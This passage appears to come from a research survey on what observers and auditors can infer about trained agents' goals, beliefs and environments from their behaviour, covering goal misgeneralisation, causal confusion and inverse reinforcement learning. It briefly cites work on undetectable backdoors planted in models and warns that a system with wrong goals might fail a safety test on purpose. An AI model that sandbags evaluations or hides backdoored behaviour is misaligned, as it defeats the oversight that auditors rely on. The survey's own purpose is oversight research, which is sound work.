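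In the third row, the agent uses its own measure of health. The observer assumes only that when the measured result is good, the agent's measure is also good at least 90% of the time. The limit for treatment 1 is then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64. Even at 100%, the limit would be −0.6 instead of −0.4, because the agent's measure might also count some bad results as good. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, both limits fall to −1.

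An agent may also fail to notice small differences between actions. If it reliably avoids the worse action only when the gap exceeds some threshold, an observer can rule out that action only if the record guarantees a gap of at least that size. In the version of the example where 80% of patients have blood pressure at 1, the guaranteed gap is 0.2, so an observer could no longer rule out treatment 0 for an agent that needs a gap of 0.25.

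Knowledge about causes can tighten the limits. Suppose the agent knows that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and the result. The success rates recorded at level 1 (100% for treatment 1 and 50% for treatment 0) would then apply to everyone after the change. The agent would choose treatment 1, although the record is the same as before. Bellot and colleagues show that even a weaker assumption, about some of the hidden factors, tightens the limits.

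### What the worst case leaves out

The theorems show when an observer can be certain, but not how often a sensible guess would be wrong. They cover every causal model that fits the record, however odd. An observer who knows some medicine may find model A far more plausible than model B. If the observer has good reason to give models like A a 95% probability, predicting treatment 1 is reasonable, even though the theorem doesn't rule out treatment 0.

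Evidence about how similar agents behaved after similar changes could justify such a judgement. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how to predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from how it was trained. The study covers more than 100 training procedures, with each agent tested in over 250 changed environments. ToMnet similarly used a population of agents to interpret a few observations of a new one. The approach is less useful when an outsider doesn't know how the agent was trained or when no one has studied similar agents.

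The theorems also assume that the observer has no record of the agent under the new conditions. An auditor with a runnable copy and a good simulator can make the change and see what the agent does. For the medical system, this would mean telling it about the second drug and recording its choice. But the auditor has to think of the right change to test, and experiments with trained agents show that an important change is easy to overlook.

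### Agents that learned a different goal

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids monsters and lava, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. A later version of the paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal.

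Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* on 50,000 levels with moved coins. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, so the trained agent seems to have picked up most of its coins by accident. In one example, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

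During training, "go to the coin" and "go to the end" lead to the same moves, so a surrogate based on either rule could be perfectly accurate on new levels like those in training. In the terms of Theorem 1, the share of the record with the coin away from the end is zero, so there is no guarantee from the record about what the agent will do in such levels.

Sometimes neither way of extending the trained behavior to new conditions is clearly right. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star. In another maze game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, which each required a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still made detours to collect all the keys before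 opening the last chest.

An observer with access to the agent's internals might still have made a wrong forecast. The CoinRun agent had a second network that estimated how much reward to expect from each state. Its estimates were highest at the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. An observer who saw these estimates could have predicted that the agent would ignore the coin, but might also have expected it to stop at the wall. When Koch and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it reached it.

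None of these experiments tested a surrogate on the moved coins. A clone with a similar network might learn the same simple rule as the agent and so predict the agent's mistake. A language model told that the task is to collect coins might predict that the agent will competently run to the coin, just as the language models predicted sensible driving in MountainCar.

### How much variety separates two goals

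A little variety in training can change which goal an agent learns. Koch and colleagues found that agents ignored the coin less often when some of their training levels had coins in random places. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them throughout the level.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, used three grid games about a mouse to measure how varied the training levels must be for an agent to learn the intended goal. In one, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, so the mouse can learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. With ordinary training on random levels, agents pursued the wrong goal until the two goals required different actions in about 10% of the levels. The figure was also about 10% in a game with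 keys and chests, but 1% was enough in a game where the cheese usually sat on a dish.

Ordinary training can miss the difference because rare levels hardly affect the average score. If 1% of levels have the cheese elsewhere and each level is worth at most one point, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. The proposed remedy trains the agent more often on levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible score and the agent's own. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on the levels where the cheese has moved, so this method trains it on more of them.

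Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this method prevents the problem for any mix of the available levels. In the corner game, every version they tested worked when only 1% of levels were separating levels. The best version worked at every share above zero that they tried, down to one level in 100,000, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score. With estimated scores, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests game. The method has nothing to select if no separating levels exist and it can't create any.

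These rare levels are the most informative part of the record for an observer. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 50 of 10,000 recorded levels, and the mouse goes to the corner every time. A surrogate that always predicts "to the cheese" gets 99.5% of the destinations right but has learned the wrong rule. Checking its predictions on those 50 levels separately would expose the error.

If the record contains no such levels, an observer can list the goals that fit it and look for a situation where they lead to different actions. Armstrong and colleagues used a similar idea to retrain their CoinRun agent. Their algorithm collected images from 50 levels with moved coins, without rewards, and produced two possible goals. A person then chose between them by looking at one typical image for each. After further training towards the chosen goal, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins, compared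 with 65.42% for an agent that pursued both goals equally, with no human choice. An auditor could use the same list of possible goals to choose which levels to test.

A readable policy can make testing less necessary. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is itself a decision tree, trained in a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner. The resulting mistake was visible in the tree, without specially designed tests. But an observer who fits a tree to the agent's record can't rely on this, because the fitted tree may match the recorded moves using a different rule from the agent's.

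### Surrogates that copy a symptom

A surrogate can also learn the wrong rule when the agent itself is behaving as intended. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a driver who brakes for a pedestrian. A dashboard light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. An imitator that sees the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings well but fails on the road. If the dashboard is covered during training, the imitator has to learn to brake for the pedestrian, and it drives well.

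"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" compared imitators with and without the previous action in their input, in MountainCar, three Atari games and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. All the imitators made almost no errors on unseen recordings. When they performed the task themselves, those given the previous action needed many more recordings to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, adding the previous action lowered the error on unseen recordings but made the imitator play worse.

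The paper reproduces an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues that had a similar result. The experiment compared an imitator that saw the car's past positions with one that did not.

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

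A surrogate may still need the agent's history to detect hidden memory, but with that history it can achieve high average accuracy without learning what makes the agent change its action. Suppose a 10,000-step record includes 100 separate periods of braking. A surrogate that always repeats the last action is wrong only at the start and end of each period, a total of 200 steps, so its fidelity is 98%. But it never predicts the start of braking, when a forecast would be most useful. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy separately for steps where the action changes.

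More recordings may not solve the problem. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which some cloned policy is guaranteed to perform as well as the original. Roughly, the clone's inputs must include every observed quantity that directly affects the original's actions, and hidden factors must not distort the link between actions and results. These conditions guarantee only that a good clone exists, so training may still produce a clone that relies on the brake light.

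Predicting an agent's actions in changed conditions is difficult because a record of what it did when the light was on does not show what it would do if somebody switched the light on. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same distinction for imitators that use past measurements. Those measurements may reflect hidden circumstances that also affect the current state, so a pattern in the record need not be a cause of the agent's action.

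An observer with query access can switch on the light in the agent's input and see whether the agent brakes. De Haan and colleagues based their remedy on such experiments. They trained one network that could work with any subset of the inputs, then searched for the subset that contained only true causes. To compare the candidate policies, each using a different subset, they either ran them in the environment or queried the expert in states where they disagreed most. In MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies solved most of the problem within tens of episodes. Expert queries also helped in those two tasks, and the method needed far fewer of them than DAgger, but they were ineffective in the Atari games.

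### Fixes since 2025

Most recent remedies deal with one kind of shortcut at a time. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to direct an imitator's attention to the relevant parts of an image, but it isn't designed to stop the imitator from copying past actions. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to find a cup by looking for the bowl that always stands next to it. This shortcut works as long as the bowl stays there, so an ordinary test would not reveal it.

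Removing the misleading input can lead a network to rely on a related one instead. *Aero-VPA* (2026) trains a network to fly a drone, and the network copied the last velocity command. When the researchers withheld that command, the network relied on the drone's measured velocity, which contains much of the same information. A surrogate that no longer receives the agent's last action might likewise infer it from the movement between two frames.

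*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) concludes that causal confusion is still unsolved. It finds that each form has needed its own fix, and that no one has shown a fix for one form to work on another, except for the general but resource-intensive method of querying the expert during training, as in DAgger. It also describes a case in which copying an input is the exact solution to the training problem, so more data can't remove the shortcut.

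An observer who suspects a shortcut can use queries to expose it. However, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can plant some behaviours that no practical number of queries would reveal.

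## What behaviour reveals about goals, beliefs and the environment

An observer who knew that the CoinRun agent was heading for the end of the level rather than the coin could have predicted what it would do when the coin moved. Researchers have therefore tried to infer agents' goals from their behaviour. Some have also tried to infer what an agent believes, or what kind of environment it learned in.

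### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy, or recordings of it, and looks for a reward that makes the policy optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identified the main difficulty, which is that many rewards can make the same policy optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal (*Learning from humans*, The Gradient). Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out trivial answers, but it doesn't show that the agent has the chosen reward.

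Suppose an agent stands in a hallway with two doors. The right door leads to a room with a charger, and the left door to an empty room. Under reward A, the agent earns 10 points for charging, which happens one step after it goes through the door. It discounts each step of delay by a factor of 0.9, so going right is worth 9 points. Under reward B, it earns 9 points for choosing the right door and nothing for charging. The agent goes right in either case, so more recordings from this hallway would not show which reward it has. The table shows two changes that would distinguish the two rewards, assuming the agent knows about each change.

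| Situation | Choice under reward A | Choice under reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Original hallway | Right | Right |
| Somebody swaps the two rooms | Left | Right |
| A button in the hallway pays 7 points at once and ends the run | Right (9 against 7) | Right (9 against 7) |
| Same button, but the agent discounts delay by 0.5 | Button (7 against 5) | Right (9 against 7) |

Either reward is enough to predict the agent's actions in the original hallway. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) stresses that predictions for a changed environment need the specific reward.

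Cao and colleagues also calculated how much remains unknown. They studied agents that mix their actions, choosing better ones more often, because the exact probabilities reveal more than a single choice does. For such an agent, every reward that fits the policy has the form

$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how random the agent is, $\gamma$ is its discount factor, and $v(s)$ is the total it expects to earn from state $s$, counting a bonus for randomness. The policy gives no information about $v$, so the observer can put in any number for each state. With 36 states and four actions, the reward consists of 144 numbers. The policy fixes 108 of them and leaves 36 free, even if the observer knows the environment, the discount factor and $\lambda$ exactly.

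Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent with two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward except for a single unknown constant. If the second environment differs only in where one action leads from one square, though, the formula implies that it removes just one of the 36 free numbers. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the general problem that an observer can't tell the original reward from an adjusted one if the adjustment leaves behaviour unchanged in both environments.

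The two recordings can also come from two agents with the same reward, as in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). But two agents trained on the same reward may not learn the same goal, as the coin experiments showed.

### Which differences matter

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) classifies the changes to a reward that different kinds of data cannot reveal. Three of its categories are easy to see in small examples.

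| Change to the reward | Example | When an optimal agent's choices differ |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Double every reward | Never |
| Potential shaping | Pay 9 points for entering the charger room instead of 10 for charging one step later | Never, if the discount factor stays the same |
| Redistribution over outcomes | Pay 8 points for trying to cross the ice instead of 10 for succeeding, when 80% of attempts succeed | When the chance of success changes |

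In the last example, suppose a safe detour is worth 9 points. The agent takes the detour under both rewards, because trying the ice is worth only 8. If the ice melts and every attempt succeeds, an agent that earns 10 points for succeeding will cross, while one that earns 8 for trying will still take the detour.

Redistribution also lets an observer assign any reward to an outcome that never happens. This is why rewards A and B predict different actions once the rooms are swapped. In the original hallway, going right never leads to the empty room, so the agent's behaviour there doesn't show how much it values that outcome.

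Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity about an agent's reward is harmless if every reward that fits its behaviour gives the same answer to the question at hand. They also prove that processing the data can't remove this ambiguity. If the agent's full action probabilities don't distinguish two rewards, a surrogate built from those probabilities can't either.

### Goals or mistakes?

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. Behaviour then has two unknown causes: the agent's reward and its planner, which is the procedure that turns a reward into actions. At least three explanations fit an agent that goes right in the hallway:

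- It values charging and picks the best action.
- It dislikes charging and always picks the worst action.
- It values nothing and goes right out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward can explain any policy, given a suitable planner (a rule for turning rewards into actions). Preferring simple explanations does not solve this, because an absurd explanation can be about as simple as the sensible one. Observing the agent in more environments does not solve it either. An agent that maximises a reward and one that minimises the negative of that reward act identically in every environment, and an observer who attributes the behaviour to habit rather than a goal can extend the habit to cover whatever the agent does next.

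For the same reason, the problem is less serious for forecasting than for judging what an agent wants. The first two explanations give the same forecast in every environment, so a forecaster can use either. Their forecasts differ if the agent's planner changes. For example, a mouse that keeps missing the cheese in a maze may be planning poorly or may not be looking for cheese. Better planning would lead it to the cheese only if it was looking for cheese.

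One reply is to assume a particular planner and work out what remains uncertain, as Skalse and colleagues do. Another is to measure the agent's abilities separately. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a method by Everitt and colleagues in which testers measure what an agent can do in controlled tasks, then calculate the best behaviour possible with those abilities. If the agent does worse than that, it may not be fully pursuing the goal. This is practical for AI systems because testers can run them many times. But it assumes that the agent tried its best in the ability tests, which is itself an assumption about its goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that a system with the wrong goals might fail a safety test on purpose.

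### Whether a goal is there to be found

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure objectively whether an agent has a goal. They criticise MacDermott and colleagues' definition, under which an agent pursues a goal to the extent that the goal predicts its behaviour. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese does equally well on every path, whether it searches with determination or wanders at random. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of zero here, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score possible in that maze.

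A mouse that reaches the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or something yellow. This uncertainty matters for prediction when the possible goals lead to different actions, as with the maze agent that had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. Other agents make behaviour harder to interpret, because a mouse that walks away from the cheese while a rival watches may be trying to mislead the rival, or it may have a poor sense of smell.

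Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that internal access would settle what an agent's goals are. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then gave the raw weights to a classifier, which did no better than chance at identifying the task each network had learned. This is weak evidence against internal access in general, because raw weights are hard to interpret, whereas the Sokoban probes detected plans in an agent's activations. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that goals can be useful for prediction, but they would rather observe agents in realistic simulations.

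*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used both kinds of evidence on GPT-OSS-20B in its gridworld. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. This behaviour fits an agent that pursues only the goal, but also one drawn to keys. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key.

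The researchers then trained a probe to reconstruct the agent's picture of the grid from its activations. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. The researchers concluded that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from the lack of a goal. That is plausible, but the 58% is hard to interpret without a baseline. On an open grid with the goal diagonally ahead, two of the four moves are right, so even a badly wrong map would make many mistakes look right by chance. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed map (87% against 83%, averaged over grid sizes). Changing activations affected the agent's actions only when the researchers changed every layer at once, so there is little evidence that the agent used the reconstructed map.

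### Inferring beliefs from a change of habit

ToMnet predicted how an agent with a false belief would move, but it did not explicitly describe the belief. Doering and colleagues trained a network to describe the beliefs of simulated pedestrians who walk between 24 locations, four in each of six categories, such as places to eat. Every location is open, but some pedestrians believe that certain ones are closed. A pedestrian picks a category, then a location in it that they believe is open, and walks there by a nearly shortest route.

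The network estimates a pedestrian's preferences from ten earlier walks. It estimates their beliefs by comparing those walks with five recent ones, since a person who suddenly stops visiting a favourite café may think it has closed. It then predicts the destination from these two estimates and the current walk so far.

The table shows how often each method's top prediction was correct for new pedestrians with combinations of beliefs that were absent from training.

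| Predictor | After half the walk | After the whole walk |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier destinations only | 14% | 14% |
| Current walk only | 28% | 44% |
| Past and current walks, trained on the same labels but without the restriction to estimated beliefs and preferences | 29% | 45% |
| Doering and colleagues' network | 38% | 56% |
| Inverse planning | 40% | 94% |

Inverse planning had the advantage of a model of how the pedestrians choose their routes. The network's 56% after the whole walk is low, given that the input by then includes the destination. Doering and colleagues attribute this to the network averaging over all the positions in a walk.

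The network was much less successful at inferring beliefs. Doering and colleagues report that it classified 76.1% of locations correctly as believed open or closed, whereas always answering "open" would be right at least 79% of the time, because no pedestrian believed that more than five of the 24 locations were closed. The network did detect some false beliefs, since its F1 score for locations believed closed was 33.3%, compared with zero for always answering "open". Removing the belief estimates changed destination accuracy by less than one percentage point. The estimates are mainly useful for hypothetical questions. When the researchers edited the estimate to mark the destination as closed, the network usually gave that destination a lower probability.

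Doering and colleagues had the true beliefs and preferences as training labels, and they do not claim that behaviour alone would identify them. It might not, because different combinations of beliefs and preferences can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a pedestrian prefers four cafés in the proportions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, but has always believed that the first café is closed. They will visit the other three 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. Another pedestrian might believe that all four are open, but dislike the first café and prefer the others in those same proportions. The two would behave the same way until the first pedestrian learned that the first café was open.

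### An agent's view of fairness and harm

Bellot and colleagues, whose theorems limit what an observer can predict after a change, also studied how an agent with accurate beliefs about its original environment would judge its own decisions. By their definition, an agent considers a decision fair if it expects the same result as it would have if the person had belonged to another group. The gap between the two expectations is

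$$\Upsilon=\hat{\mathbb{E}}[Y_{d,z_1}\mid z_0]-\hat{\mathbb{E}}[Y_d\mid z_0],$$

where $Y$ is the result on a scale from 0 to 1, $d$ is the decision, $z_0$ is the person's actual group and $z_1$ is the other group.

Suppose a treatment works for 70% of the women in the record. The agent's model could imply any success rate from 0% to 100% for the same women had they been men, so the gap between that rate and the actual one could be anywhere from −70 to +30 percentage points. This range always includes zero, so an auditor can never prove from behaviour that the agent considers a decision unfair. The range is also always 100 points wide, which is too wide to prove that the agent considers the decision close to fair. An auditor can still measure whether men and women receive different treatment or get different results, because that does not depend on the agent's beliefs.

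Harm is easier to infer. Bellot and colleagues define the harm of a decision, compared with a default, as the share of cases in which the default would have worked and the decision does not. If the default works at rate $q$ and the decision at rate $p$, this share must be between

$$\max(0,\,q-p)\quad\text{and}\quad\min(q,\,1-p).$$

In the earlier medical example, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. If the agent chooses treatment 0 when treatment 1 is the default, it must believe that this harms between 20% and 60% of patients. These bounds follow from the paper's definition of harm. The formula in its theorem instead bounds the share of patients for whom both treatments would work, which seems to be a mistake, because it would put the harm at 100% if both treatments always worked.

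The record shows how often each treatment works for the same kind of patient, so it supports limits on harm. It can't support limits on fairness because it doesn't include how a woman would have responded if she had been a man.

### Recovering the environment from an agent's choices

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its policy and its environment. *General agents contain world models* instead infers how the environment works from the agent's policy and a set of chosen goals. It proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, its choices reveal the probability of each possible result of each action.

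Suppose a tester wants to know how often a step to the left on the ice succeeds. The tester gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Move up first, then try the step ten times and succeed at most $k$ times.
- Move down first, then try the step ten times and succeed more than $k$ times.

A competent agent chooses the option that is more likely to work, and its first move reveals the choice: down for more than $k$ successes, up for at most $k$. Suppose the true success rate is 80% and the agent has ten attempts. The chance of more than seven successes is 68%, so the agent moves down when $k$ is 7. The chance of at most eight is 62%, so it moves up when $k$ is 8. The method subtracts a half from the value at which the agent switches and divides by the number of attempts, so the estimate is (8 − 0.5)/10, or 75%. With 100 attempts, the agent would switch at 80 and the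 estimate would be 79.5%. The tester needs only the first move for each goal, so the agent never has to make the 100 attempts. The tester can find the switch with about seven queries by halving the range of possible values of $k$ each time.

The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more competent or can handle longer goals. For a true probability $P$, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

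where $n$ is the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence. The agent's chance of achieving any such goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The table gives the largest error for the ice, where $P$ is 0.8.

| Longest goal | Agent's success, relative to the best possible | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 subgoals | 90% | 0.19 |
| 101 subgoals | 90% | 0.06 |
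| 101 subgoals | 10% | 0.18 |
| 1,001 subgoals | 10% | 0.06 |

Rare results are harder to recover. For a result with a probability of 0.001, the error from the second row's agent could be as large as 0.005, five times the probability. The paper also proves that an agent's choices reveal nothing about these probabilities if its goals concern only the next step. Any choice would be optimal for such goals if every action had the same effects, so no choice can rule out that possibility.

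A simpler version of the method was tested in random environments with 20 states and five actions, on agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. For goals with a length setting of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps to 0.034 for agents with 10,000. Increasing the setting to 600 lowered the error for the 10,000-step agents only to 0.031. The remaining error probably reflects the agents' own limited experience. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average, and estimating a 20% probability from 100 tries gives a typical error of about 0.03.

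The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But the test was easy in another way, because each agent chose its actions by planning with an explicit world model, though the tester did not see that model. A network without an explicit model might behave less consistently.

The main practical limit is that the agent must accept goals chosen by the tester. The Atari and Sokoban agents in the earlier experiments don't, because each learned to pursue one fixed goal. A language-model agent accepts written goals, but it would have to handle long and unusual ones competently. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment.

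The same method can recover an agent's beliefs if the agent acts consistently with its world model, even when that model is wrong. This could help an overseer find mistaken beliefs before they lead to a harmful action.

### Recovering the training environment

An agent with one fixed goal can also reveal something about the environment it was trained in. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, removed all the obstacles from a grid and noticed that a trained agent kept following its old path. It had memorised a route, so its choices still contained information about the missing obstacles.

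One experiment tested whether 20 floor plans of 7×7 squares could be reconstructed from the policies of agents trained on them. The agents sensed only the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions. A search program proposed floor plans, trained a new agent on each, and compared its policy with the target's. It kept the closest matches, combined and altered them, and repeated the process. This recovered 89.6% of the squares correctly for DQN agents, compared with 61.3% for a random search. For agents whose action probabilities were visible, the figures were 95.8% and 68.6%. The observer already knew the reward, the position of the goal and some rules of building design, such as that walls are one square thick.

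Pan and colleagues also tried to identify which of several known versions of a robot or road an agent had trained on. They trained other agents on each version, scored each agent on all the versions, and used the pattern of scores to classify the target agent. The method identified the right version 81% of the time for Hopper and 82% for HalfCheetah, with six versions of each, and 94% of the time for a racing car with five levels of road friction.

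These methods work because the agents adapted too closely to one environment. Pan and colleagues expect them to fail for an agent that learns to navigate anywhere, since its policy would no longer depend on the original floor plan. *General agents contain world models* relies instead on an agent that can pursue many different goals.

### What an observer can recover

| Information | Access needed | Recoverable? | Source |
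|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, from one environment | Exact action probabilities, the environment's rules, the discount factor and the agent's randomness | Partly: one unknown number per state remains | Cao and colleagues |
| Reward, from two discount factors or sufficiently different environments | The same information for both | Fully, except for a constant | Cao and colleagues |
| Reward, when the agent's planner is unknown | Any amount of behaviour | Not without a further assumption | Armstrong and Mindermann |
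| Which places an agent believes are closed | Past and current walks, plus true beliefs for training | Partly: F1 score of 33% | Doering and colleagues |
| Whether an agent considers a decision fair | Decisions and results, with every action in the record | Not recoverable | Bellot and colleagues |
| How much harm an agent thinks a decision does | Decisions and results, with every action in the record | Partly: within limits | Bellot and colleagues |
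| Probabilities of each action's results | Queries with goals chosen by the tester | Almost fully, if the agent is competent at long goals | *General agents contain world models* |
| Training floor plan | Queries, plus the reward, the goal's position and building rules | Partly: 90–96% of squares | Pan and colleagues |
| Which known version of a robot or road an agent trained on | A runnable copy and a simulator for each version | Partly: right in 81–94% of cases | Pan and colleagues |
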